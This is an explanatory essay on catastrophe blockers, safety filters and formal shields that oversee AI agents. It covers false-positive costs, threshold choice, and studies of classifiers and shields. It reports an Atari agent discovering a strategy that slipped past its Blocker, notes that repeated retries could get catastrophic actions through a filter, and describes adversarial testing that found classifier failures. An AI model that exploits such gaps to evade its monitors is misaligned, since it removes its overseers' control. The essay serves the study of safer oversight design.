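# Over-cautious catastrophe blockers: what they cost in exploration, performance and competitiveness

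## What a catastrophe blocker does and when a block is a mistake

A catastrophe blocker is a human, a classifier or a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and stops the ones it judges catastrophic. Examples include the safety driver in a self-driving test car and the software that screens a coding agent's commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent now sends each tool call through a classifier by default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. A missed catastrophe can do far more harm than a needless interruption, so developers usually set blockers to err towards blocking. As a result, blockers also stop useful actions. How much is lost this way, and whether competing developers will keep accepting the loss, is less clear.

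### One step of a blocked agent

Most research on blockers comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the current screen of a video game, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which training adjusts to increase the total reward. The agent also has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, because it would never find a better action if it only repeated the best one so far.

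Exploration is dangerous because a model-free agent, one that builds no model of how its environment works, learns that an action is terrible only by taking it or a similar one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and in effect try everything. That is acceptable in a video game but not for a surgical robot, whose mistakes can be irreversible.

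A blocker sits between the agent and the environment. When the agent proposes action *a* in state *s*, the blocker examines the pair (*s*, *a*) and either passes *a* on or stops it. Some action is still needed after a block, for example when the agent is driving a moving car, so a replacement action *a\** usually goes to the environment instead. The agent may also receive a penalty in place of the normal reward, to teach it not to propose *a* again. Control engineers call much the same arrangement a safety filter. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides it into a monitor that quantifies the risk, a safe policy that supplies the replacement action, and a rule for when to intervene. A blocker computed from a model of the environment and a formal safety requirement is called a shield.

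### Why poor actions get through

Paul Christiano's post *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) is an early statement of the problem. It defines a catastrophe as something we would not accept even once, such as a car speeding up to 65 mph on a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. It scores a learning algorithm separately on the probability of a catastrophe and the reward the agent collects if none happens. An oracle, such as a quality analyst reading transcripts, decides which runs count as catastrophic. In Christiano's setting, nobody has time to consult the oracle while the agent is acting, so he proposed training the agent beforehand against an adversary that searches for situations in which it fails. People who build blockers instead assume that something can review every action in time.

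If the two numbers are kept apart, the blocker can handle catastrophes and leave the agent to learn everything else by trial and error. Driving too slowly, for example, is a poor action, but it does little harm and the agent learns from it.

To block poor actions, an overseer needs a fair idea of which actions are good, and that takes much more knowledge than recognising that a car is about to hit a pedestrian. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) shows how an overseer can block poor actions without blocking the best one. If the overseer's estimate of each action's long-run value is off by at most β, the overseer can remove every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest. The best action always survives, because error can lower its estimate by at most β and raise a rival's by at most β. Any other action that survives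 is at most 4β worse than the best. This guarantee requires value estimates with a known error bound for every action, and someone who has those is already close to being able to do the task.

### The 2017 Atari study

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether an agent could learn a task under a blocker without a single catastrophe. It used three Atari games and defined a catastrophe in each: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on Level 1 in Road Runner. All three are "locally avoidable" in the paper's terms, meaning that an overseer with no skill at the game can see the catastrophe coming and prevent it at the last moment.

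Two of the researchers took turns watching a slowed-down game frame by frame for about four and a half hours and blocking catastrophic actions. The team then trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate their decisions. The game went back to full speed, and the Blocker took over from the humans and oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours. In Pong, the replacement for a blocked action was always "up". In Space Invaders, it was the agent's own action with the shot removed. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again, and the Blocker always allowed the action that looked least dangerous so that the agent could never run out of moves.

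The classifier gives each proposed action a score, and the Blocker stops any action whose score exceeds a threshold. Saunders and colleagues wanted essentially no misses and accepted false positives to get there. They started with a very low threshold, which blocks many actions, and raised it gradually until the agent could learn the task. This rule was sufficient for their games, but it stops at the most cautious setting that makes learning possible. Weighing the benefits of the last few blocks against their drawbacks requires a different way of choosing the threshold.

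With no oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With blocking, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, blocking cut deaths by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier Road Runner Blocker had failed. Agents in that game can learn to die at the right moment so that they replay part of Level 1 for more points. The Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. That position presumably looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data. The researchers spent twenty minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier, and the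 death rate dropped twentyfold.

Agents trained for comparison received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nobody blocked their actions. They never stopped causing catastrophes, even though in Pong and Road Runner the penalty exceeded anything they could earn in a game. In Pong this was because of forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. A blocker for such an agent has to stay on permanently, so it also keeps blocking safe actions by mistake.

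Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that blocking harmed learning. The blocked agents seemed to improve faster than the penalty-only agents and scored much better overall. This is encouraging, but the comparison is lenient because heavy penalties are also a handicap. An earlier draft, reproduced in Evans's slides *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, also included a comparison with ordinary Pong, where no catastrophes were defined. Agents that had to avoid the forbidden zone took longer to master the game. In that draft, the blocked agent also ended slightly below the penalised one, because the Blocker was "overly conservative" and stopped some safe moves.

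Similarly, the Blocker in Space Invaders rules out the strategy of shooting a slit through your own barrier and firing from behind it. This apparently didn't hurt the agents' performance, because they did not use that strategy anyway, but it might have hurt a stronger player's.

Later evidence from language-model agents casts doubt on the idea that interruptions are harmless. In one setting of *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a small model answered multi-step questions, and every kind of intervention lowered its score below what it achieved without interventions. The agent scored 51.0 with a trained critic at one threshold and 49.0 with a policy that intervened equally often without the critic's judgement, so most of the damage seems to have come from the interruption itself. Because those interventions targeted ordinary failures,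 this finding is more a reason for caution about the 2017 result than a refutation of it.

The other limit was the human's time, which is the time per label multiplied by the number of frames watched per catastrophe seen and by the number of catastrophes the classifier needs. For Pong that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. An agent that already avoided catastrophes would attempt one only about every 100,000 frames, which would raise the total to 110 days. Examples of catastrophes are therefore scarce when an agent is already fairly safe, and a classifier trained on few examples is uncertain. The more recent *UniIntervene++* (2026) automates more of the human's work by having a learned agent decide when to step in on a physical robot, with the human as a backstop.

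### Four outcomes

Each decision by a blocker ends in one of four ways.

| | Catastrophic action | Acceptable action |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocked** | Correct block | False positive |
| **Allowed** | Miss | Correct pass |

The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that the blocker stops, and the miss rate is the share of catastrophic actions it lets through. Acceptable actions include merely poor ones, so blocking a clumsy but harmless move is a false positive.

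The two rates have different denominators, which matters when catastrophes are rare. The trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames. If its blocker wrongly stopped 1% of acceptable actions, it would produce roughly a thousand false positives for every catastrophe it prevented. A longer task is also more likely to include a false positive. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives the chance of at least one in an episode of *T* steps as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the chance at each step. At 1% per step, a fifty-step task has about a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

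A false positive is much harder to spot than a miss, because nobody sees how the blocked action would have turned out.

### Risk or result

One way to tell whether a block was a mistake is to work out afterwards what would have happened without it. Google did this with its self-driving cars, whose test drivers took over for safety reasons 69 times in one reporting period. The company, quoted by 9to5Google, said it replayed each incident in a simulator as if the driver had not intervened. Fortune (2016) reported that the car would have touched another object in 13 of the 69 incidents.

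In the other 56 takeovers, the drivers had a few seconds to respond to a car doing something odd, and they could not know what would happen if they didn't intervene. These takeovers were mistakes only if judged by the result, which would mean that drivers were wrong four times out of five. Consumer Watchdog reports that Google also found behaviour in the 56, such as misreading traffic lights, that could cause a collision somewhere else.

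Suppose a blocker stops an action that has a 1% chance of disaster, and a replay shows that the action would have gone well. A replay would show this 99 times in 100 whether or not the block was wise, so the result is almost no evidence about whether the block was a mistake. Plaut and colleagues account for this by defining their agent's payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of those payoffs, so an agent that takes a hundred 1% risks survives them all with probability 0.99^100, about 37%. Letting all hundred actions through would therefore probably end in disaster, even though each one would probably have been fine. Likewise, an allowed action that went well does not show that the blocker was right to allow it.

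A block therefore has to be judged by the risk that someone could have known about at the time. Whether a 1% risk justifies a block depends on how bad the disaster would be and how useful the action is. A commenter on Christiano's post similarly argued that if the oracle looks only at outcomes, no policy counts as safe in an environment that can produce the catastrophe whatever the agent does. The oracle needs to consider whether anyone could have known that the action would cause harm.

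Some researchers judge a block by its outcome. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) presents a method that filters a language model's text as the model writes it, and calls an intervention unnecessary if the text would have ended up safe without it. This definition is useful because it lets the method cap the share of safe texts it alters. But it is too harsh for judging single blocks, because it counts nearly every block of a small but real risk as a mistake.

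Outcomes are still evidence when there are enough of them. Plaut and colleagues note that in the real world we can observe whether a catastrophe occurred but not how probable it was, so the only way to check a risk estimate is to look at many similar cases. Thirteen contacts in 69 cases is a risk of nearly one in five, which supports the drivers' habit of taking over. If a blocker estimated a 1% risk for each of ten thousand actions and stopped them all, and replays found no harm in any of them, the estimate would be too high and most of the blocks would have been mistakes.

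"Could have known" can include information the blocker didn't have. If the blocker never received a document showing that the user had permission, its decision may be sensible given the evidence it had, but the block is still a false positive that better design would have prevented.

### Where over-caution comes from

The most obvious source of mistaken blocks is uncertain prediction. A classifier that can't cleanly separate dangerous actions from safe ones has to refuse doubtful ones to keep its miss rate low. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured this in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball past a movable obstacle and the filter brakes the ball when it refuses an action. They set each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. At that setting, even a classifier given the exact positions of the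 ball and obstacle refused 26% of safe actions. Since it had all the relevant information, the mistakes came from the classifier itself.

Missing context is a separate problem that a better classifier does not fix. A safe situation and a dangerous one can look identical to a blocker, which then has to stop both to stop the dangerous one. Mootz and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the share of safe actions a blocker must refuse. They sort all recorded actions into cells, each containing the cases that the blocker treats alike. A blocker that accepts no dangerous actions has to refuse every cell that contains one, so it refuses at least the share of safe actions in those cells.

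One of the filters tested used a compressed version of the camera image that had lost the obstacle. On 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the obstacle stood, one safe and one dangerous, it never distinguished the two, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. On ordinary data it refused 30% of safe actions, while a filter whose compression kept the obstacle refused 16% at about the same miss rate. The planner reached 39% of its reachable goals with the obstacle-blind filter and 72% with the other, as many as with no filter. This is one small environment, but it shows that some over-caution can be avoided without accepting more misses overall.

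For agents that handle files and messages, whether a block is a mistake may depend on a single fact. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that checks each step of a language-model agent, and built pairs of tasks that have the same goal and history but differ in one detail, such as a permission or a recipient. For example, an agent may need to send personal data to an authorised recipient to do its job, but sending the same data to anyone else would be a leak.

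Vague rules also lead to mistaken blocks. The overseer decides what counts as "unacceptable under any circumstances", and a classifier has to infer that standard from examples. Gu and colleagues observe that most agent-safety datasets give only a label, safe or unsafe. Annotators can explain what is wrong with an unsafe step, but a safe step has no violation to describe, so the monitor gets no explanation of why a suspicious-looking action is fine. To fix this, they have the monitor write rules from its own false alarms. A rule is kept only if it clears at least half of the false alarms it is tested on and none of the known violations, so the fix also favours caution. The problem is harder when the overseer cannot follow the agent's reasoning. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano gave the example of an AI that defends a particle accelerator design with physics nobody understands. The overseer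 can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it, but a policy of refusal permanently rules out a large range of things the AI could do.

Some over-caution is deliberate. Evans's slides recommend that the human block well before an action becomes dangerous, both to allow for slips and because a generous boundary may be easier for the classifier to learn. In the Pong draft, the training data from the human's blocking had no frames with the paddle less than 20 from the forbidden zone. The Blocker had to stop downward moves at distances just above 20, but stopping them much beyond 23 would constrain the agent unnecessarily.

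## Choosing how much risk to block

A blocker can usually only estimate how likely an action is to be catastrophic, so its developer has to choose the threshold at which it blocks the action. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues used trial and error to find the most cautious threshold at which their agent could still learn. Another method, from decision theory, sets the threshold by comparing how harmful it would be to block a safe action with how harmful it would be to allow a catastrophic one.

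### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is catastrophic, *H* the harm if a catastrophic action goes through, and *g* the value lost when the blocker stops an acceptable one. Allowing the action has an expected cost of *pH*. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*g*, because a block loses something only if the action was acceptable. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

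*pH* > (1 − *p*)*g*.

Adding *pg* to both sides gives *p*(*g* + *H*) > *g*, so the blocker should stop the action when

*p* > *g*/(*g* + *H*).

Suppose a coding agent proposes a command that might delete a customer database. If losing the database would cost $100,000 and a needless block wastes $10 of work, the threshold for blocking is a 10/100,010 chance of deletion, or about 0.01%. The blocker should therefore stop the command even if it is 99.9% likely to be harmless.

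*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) shows that the same formula applies to any classifier for which one kind of error is worse than the other. The formula reflects the principle that the best decision can be to act on the less likely possibility. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

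Elkan also warns against measuring the two costs from different starting points. A well-known set of German credit data came with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing a good customer, and 0 for either correct decision. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so refusing a good customer should have the same cost as refusing a bad one. For a blocker, the natural starting point is the outcome of the replacement action. Then *g* is how much better an acceptable action would have been than its replacement, and *H* is how much worse a catastrophic one would have been. This makes *g* small when the replacement is almost as good, but it may be the value of the whole task if the block ends the task.

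Elkan's figures for card payments show how much the right threshold can vary between actions. The bank earns 2% on a legitimate payment and loses the full amount on a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. For a $100 payment, *g* is $22 and *H* is $120, so the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud is above about 15%. For a $10,000 payment, the threshold is about 2%. An agent that both reads and deletes files has the same problem, because any single threshold will be too strict for reading or too lax for deleting.

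As *H* grows, *g*/(*g* + *H*) shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the blocker stops every action that carries any risk, however useful. A trained classifier almost never gives a risk of exactly zero, so in practice the blocker stops every action. A usable blocker therefore has to treat the harm as finite, even if enormous. Its designer can still refuse to accept a catastrophe under any circumstances, if that refusal applies to actions known to be catastrophic. People who would never knowingly run over a pedestrian still drive, although driving always carries a small chance of it.

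The derivation also assumes that blocking is safe, which it often isn't. A car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a crash. If the replacement action has a probability *q* of catastrophe, blocking adds *qH* of expected harm, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*H* > (1 − *p*)*g*. With unlimited harm, this reduces to *p* > *q*, which means choosing the less risky action.

*H* covers harm to everyone, so a developer who pays for only part of it will arrive at a higher threshold.

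### The trade-off curve

The cost rule gives a threshold, but the number of mistakes at that threshold depends on how well the blocker distinguishes catastrophic actions from acceptable ones. Suppose a blocker gives each action a risk score. The scores of acceptable actions are normally distributed, and so are the scores of catastrophic actions, with the same spread but a mean three standard deviations higher. The developer picks a cut-off, and the blocker stops every action that scores above it.

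To catch 90% of catastrophic actions, the cut-off has to be 1.28 standard deviations below their mean score, which is 1.72 above the mean for acceptable actions. The blocker then also stops about 4% of acceptable actions. To catch 99%, the cut-off has to drop to 0.67 above the acceptable mean, and the blocker stops a quarter of acceptable actions. To catch 99.9%, it has to drop slightly below the acceptable mean, and the blocker stops more than half of acceptable actions.

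| Miss rate | False-positive rate | Harm at which this setting is best |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 52,000 × *g* |
| 1% | 25% | 1.2 million × *g* |
| 0.1% | 54% | 12 million × *g* |

The last column applies the cost rule to an agent for which one proposed action in 100,000 is catastrophic. In the 1% row, a score exactly at the cut-off is about 12 times as likely to come from an acceptable action as from a catastrophic one. Catastrophic actions are also 100,000 times rarer, so an action with that score has about a one in 1.2 million chance of being catastrophic. Blocking it is worthwhile only if *H* is more than 1.2 million times *g*.

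A blocker that stops half of all safe actions could therefore be set correctly, but only if the harm of a catastrophe is immense compared with the value of a typical action. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of harm. Between the last two rows, a tenfold increase in *H* raises the false-positive rate from 25% to 54%, and few people could estimate the harm of a catastrophe to within a factor of ten. Real scores may also not be normally distributed. Very low miss rates depend on the few catastrophic actions that look safest, for which a developer has the least data.

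### When catastrophes are rare

If a blocker has a false-positive rate of 0.5% and a miss rate of 10%, and one action in 100,000 is again catastrophic, a million actions include ten catastrophic ones. The blocker stops nine of them, lets one through, and wrongly stops about 5,000 acceptable actions, so only about one block in 560 is correct.

This doesn't show that the blocker is too strict, because nine averted catastrophes are worth 5,000 wrong blocks if a catastrophe is more than about 560 times as bad as a wrong block. But a blocker can be worth having overall and still have a bad threshold. With the settings in the first row of the table, a million actions would produce about 43,000 wrong blocks and nine correct ones, or roughly 4,800 wrong blocks per catastrophe averted. If *H* is 20,000 times *g*, the blocker is worth having on average, but the actions just above the cut-off have only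 a one in 52,000 chance of being catastrophic, so blocking them loses more than it saves. The blocker is therefore over-conservative, and a higher threshold would improve it.

Computer security has the same difficulty. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms falls from 66% to 58%. Changing the false-alarm rate would have a much larger effect.

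Axelsson worried that the person watching the alarms would learn to ignore them. No experiments had tested this in computer security, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. An automatic blocker doesn't need anyone's attention, so it can keep working even when the proportion of false alarms would make an alarm useless. Axelsson's worry applies again if a person can override the block.

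The rarity of catastrophes also makes risk scores misleading. Developers often train a classifier on data with a much higher share of catastrophes than the agent's proposed actions will contain, because otherwise there would be too few to learn from. The classifier then overestimates risk in use. Under Elkan's correction, if half the training examples were catastrophic but only one action in 100,000 is catastrophic in use, a score of 99% corresponds to a real probability of about 0.1%. A developer who compared the uncorrected score with *g*/(*g* + *H*) would block far too much.

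Ling and Sheng describe a way round this that works if the classifier at least ranks actions correctly. The developer can try different thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost. For a blocker, this takes many labelled catastrophes. If the blocker misses 0.1% of catastrophes, a thousand labelled catastrophes would include one miss on average, which is too few to tell whether the true rate is 0.1% or 0.3%.

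### Wrong blocks over a whole task

If errors are independent, a blocker with a 0.5% false-positive rate has about a 63% chance of wrongly blocking at least one action in a 200-action task.

Wrong blocks usually aren't independent, because a blocker that misjudges one command will tend to misjudge similar ones. The average is still one wrong block per 200-action task, but the blocks bunch together. If they all fell in a tenth of the tasks, 90% of tasks would have none and the others would have ten each on average. Fewer tasks would be affected, but those might be impossible to finish.

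*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, gives an example of false alarms concentrated on harder questions. Its classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers, wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. At such rates, a research chemist would often trigger the filter, but an average over all users would hide this because most people would rarely trigger it.

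Whether a blocker's errors are independent also affects what happens when an agent retries a blocked action. If they are independent, an agent could repeat a safe action and would nearly always get it through. But with a 10% miss rate, ten attempts would also get a catastrophic action past the blocker about 65% of the time. If the errors are systematic, repeating the action doesn't help in either case, and an agent with a blocked safe action has to find another way to do the task.

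### Loosening, improving and redefining

A developer whose blocker stops too much can raise its threshold, which reduces false positives but increases misses. In the normal-distribution example, accepting a 10% miss rate instead of 1% reduces the false-positive rate from 25% to 4%.

A more accurate blocker has fewer false positives at any given miss rate. If the two means were four standard deviations apart instead of three, a 1% miss rate would come with a false-positive rate of about 5% instead of 25%. Anthropic similarly improved its request classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor, and was also harder to break. Part of the improvement came from checking in two stages. A classifier that takes little compute screens everything and passes anything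 suspicious to a more accurate one. A false positive in the first stage only triggers a second check, so that stage can be very strict without causing many refusals of harmless requests. In the 2025 paper, larger classifiers also generally made fewer false positives on chemistry questions at the same level of robustness.

Better training can have a similar effect for agents. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a model to check each tool call before an agent makes it. After the first round of training, the model was much worse at recognising safe actions than unsafe ones. The second round gave more weight to whichever group the model was currently judging less accurately. Compared with the same training without the reweighting, agents scored up to 6.7 points higher on useful work, and attacks on them succeeded only 0.3 points more often. Some of the gain may therefore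 come from blocking less rather than judging better, but the increase in risk was very small for the gain in useful work.

A developer can also change the definition of what is forbidden. If a company decides that its agent may now send files to an outside contractor, blocking such a transfer becomes a false positive where it used to be correct, even though the blocker has not changed. *SkillGuard* (2026) describes a system that denies an agent's add-on skills any permission not granted in advance. The system lowered the success rate on harmless tasks by 6.5%, and the effect depended partly on how complete the list of permissions was. Adding a missing permission removes wrong blocks without making the system better at recognising danger.

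These changes can look identical from outside because each reduces the number of blocks. Telling them apart requires knowing what happened to the miss rate and whether the definition of a catastrophe stayed the same.

### The Redwood experiment

On the trade-off curve, very low miss rates come with many false positives. Even so, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports a case in which strict thresholds did little harm to performance.

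The team, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, had a language model continue fan-fiction stories by one sentence. They defined a catastrophe as any sentence that introduced or worsened an injury at least as bad as a cut or bruise. Contractors labelled examples, and the researchers trained a classifier on the labels, counting every "unsure" as an injury. When the classifier scored a sentence above the threshold, the system discarded it and the language model wrote another, up to 100 times.

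To choose the threshold, the researchers asked contractors to compare pairs of sentences for quality. A quality score of 50% would mean that filtered sentences were as good as unfiltered ones. They chose the lowest threshold at which they were confident that the quality score stayed above 48%. That threshold was a classifier score of about 0.2%, and the real probability of injury at that score was probably lower, because the training data had more injuries than ordinary stories do.

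The researchers tested four versions of the classifier at these thresholds on about 100,000 sentences, 2,447 of them injurious. Each version missed only two or three of the injurious sentences but rejected between 24.5% and 27.8% of the harmless ones, or about ten false positives for every injurious sentence caught. In a direct comparison on 5,000 story openings, the filtered sentences still scored between 49.2% and 49.6% for quality.

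The strict threshold caused a high false-positive rate, but the false positives did almost no harm because the language model could write another sentence that was just as good. In the cost rule, *g* was therefore close to zero, which made a threshold close to zero reasonable. The main drawback was extra computation, because the classifier rejected 50–60% of the sentences proposed during filtering and the system had to write, on average, two or more for each one it used.

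For a few openings, such as one in which a character recalls somebody dying in his arms, the filter rejected all 100 attempts. The researchers counted these as defeats for the filter, but there were too few to change the average quality score much. Someone writing a war novel would find the same filter far more restrictive.

Ziegler and colleagues attributed much of the system's reliability to the fact that strict thresholds happened to do little harm to story quality on this task, and they called for tests on other kinds of open-ended writing. The low miss rate applied only to ordinary stories. Contractors who deliberately looked for failures with a special editing tool found one every 13 minutes against the basic classifier. Training on such failures raised the time to 26 minutes but made no visible difference to the trade-off curve on ordinary stories. After about an hour with the tool,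 one researcher found that the classifier failed to flag a sentence in which a character's heart explodes.

The classifier was tiny by current standards, so its exact error rates are mainly of historical interest. But its false positives did little harm because a good alternative existed, and that reason doesn't depend on the classifier's size.

### Whether agents have an alternative

Some agent guardrails also let the agent try again. *OSGuard* (2026) deals with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its guardrail returns a short explanation with each block, and the agent proposes a different action from the same state. But actions are often harder to replace than sentences. If a user asks an agent to delete an old folder, no other action will achieve the same result.

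Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, show how much false positives can reduce task completion in that situation. They gave simulated household robots 300 safe tasks and compared several guardrails. The agent completed 61.87% of the tasks with no guardrail, 59.20% with a guardrail that wrongly stopped 2.68% of them, and 45.15% with one that wrongly stopped 26.76%.

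That last figure is almost exactly what one would expect if every wrongly stopped task were lost, since 73.24% of 61.87% is 45.3%. The false-positive rate was about the same as Redwood's, but here the false positives made the agent fail more than a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. The two rates measure different things, because Redwood counted single sentences and Wang and colleagues counted whole tasks. Up to 99 more attempts remain after a sentence is wrongly rejected, but there may be no second attempt at a task.

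Results for agents that use software tools tend to fall between these extremes. Zheng and colleagues' step-by-step checker reduced the success rate of attacks by 77.3% and lowered the agents' score on useful work by only 2.8 points. In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers found 129 runs in which guardrails stopped a coding agent from doing something abnormal, and in 100 of those the agent still completed all the harmless work. Some harmless work was lost in 55 runs overall. The main remaining problem was agents giving up after a block when they could safely have continued.

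The loss from a wrong block therefore depends partly on the agent. If developers trained agents to look for another route after a block, *g* would fall, and the same blocker could use a stricter threshold without increasing the total loss from wrong blocks.

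## How permissive a formally verified shield can be

A trained classifier blocks some safe actions because it can't tell them apart from dangerous ones. A shield with an exact model of the environment avoids this problem, because its designer can prove which actions are safe and allow all of them. In practice a shield must allow less, because its model is never quite exact and most environments involve some unavoidable risk.

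### Computing the allowed actions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build a shield from a safety requirement and an abstraction of the environment. The requirement is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The abstraction is a simplified model of how the environment may respond to each action, and it leaves out everything irrelevant to safety.

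An algorithm combines the two into a game between the agent and an opponent that represents the environment. The opponent can choose any response the model permits, and the agent wins if the game never reaches a forbidden state. To find the states from which the agent can always win, the algorithm starts with every state that isn't forbidden. It then repeatedly deletes any state in which every available action could lead to a forbidden or deleted state. When there are no more states to delete, those that remain form the winning region. The shield then removes every action that could take the agent out of that region.

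The repeated deletion lets the shield act early enough to prevent an accident. A car travelling fast towards a cliff can reach a point where it has not yet crashed but can no longer brake in time. The algorithm deletes the states beyond that point, so the shield makes the car slow down before it gets there.

The paper's worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it could add 6 litres before the agent can close it, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93. After the valve closes, the tank could lose 3 litres before the agent can reopen it, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Between those levels, the agent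 is free to learn how to run the heater cheaply.

Requirements of this kind have a single most permissive shield. If one safe shield allows action *a* in some state and another allows action *b*, both actions keep the agent inside the winning region, where it can stay safe regardless of what it did before. A third shield can therefore allow both. Combining all safe shields in this way produces one that allows every action any of them allows. Any other action could lead to a state from which the environment can force a violation, so no safe shield can allow it.

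This argument works only for requirements that something bad never happens. It fails for a requirement such as "the parcel eventually arrives", which is violated by waiting forever even though no single extra minute of waiting violates it.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, but only relative to the abstraction. For every action it blocks, there is some environment consistent with the abstraction in which that action would create a chance of violation that the agent could not later remove. The action may create no such chance in the real environment, in which case the block is a false positive.

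### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. In what Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions and the agent picks one. In post-posed shielding, the agent picks any action, and the shield replaces it only if it is unsafe.

Both arrangements allow the same safe actions. An agent given a list of them picks its favourite, whereas a correcting shield, in its basic form, substitutes an arbitrary safe action, which may be much worse than the agent's second choice. In the cost rule, this raises *g*, the value lost through a wrong block, without making anything safer.

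In the paper's solution, the agent submits a ranking of actions. The shield executes the first safe one and substitutes a different action only if every ranked action is unsafe. In one of the paper's grid worlds, the only agent that found the best path ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrected ones.

Correction has the advantage of working with a trained agent that nobody intends to retrain, and the agent needs no information about the shield. But an agent that is still learning generally also needs to observe the shield's internal state. In the water tank, for example, the allowed actions depend on how long ago the valve last moved.

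### Relative thresholds

If any flight could end in a collision, a requirement of zero risk would keep a drone on the ground. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore allow limited risks. For each action *a*, they compute *v*(*a*), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking *a*. Let *v*\* be this probability for the safest action available. The shield allows *a* if

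δ × *v*(*a*) ≤ *v*\*,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the shield is. When δ is 1, the shield allows only the safest actions. When δ is 0.5, it allows actions with up to twice the minimum risk, and when δ is 0.1, up to ten times. When δ is 0, it blocks nothing.

The threshold is relative because in some states every action is dangerous. If a robot's safest move has a 20% risk, an absolute limit of 5% would permit no move. The relative rule always allows at least the safest action.

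A strict shield can still keep an agent from making progress. Jansen and colleagues propose lowering δ slightly when this happens and restoring it once progress resumes. The shield stores the risks in a table, so changing δ requires no new computation. The cost rule gives this method some support, because a block that ends a task loses more than one that delays it. But the method lets the agent take more risk whenever it is stuck, whether or not the task is worth the risk.

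The remedy also fails in an important case. If the safest action has no risk, *v*\* is zero, and the shield allows only zero-risk actions for any δ above zero. Lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.01 then changes nothing, and lowering it to 0 removes the shield. A robot that can always stay safe by standing still would remain stuck until the shield was removed.

Another problem is that the rule is applied to each action separately. *v*(*a*) assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, which it may not. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an environment with states, actions and chance.) An agent goes through two stages, each with a safe action and an action that has a 10% risk of catastrophe, and then a last stage with an unavoidable 10% risk. At each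 of the first two stages, the risky action raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%. A shield with δ at 0.5 allows it both times, because 19% is less than twice 10%. An agent that takes both risks has a total risk of 27.1%. Under a 20% limit on total risk, the agent could have taken either one but not both.

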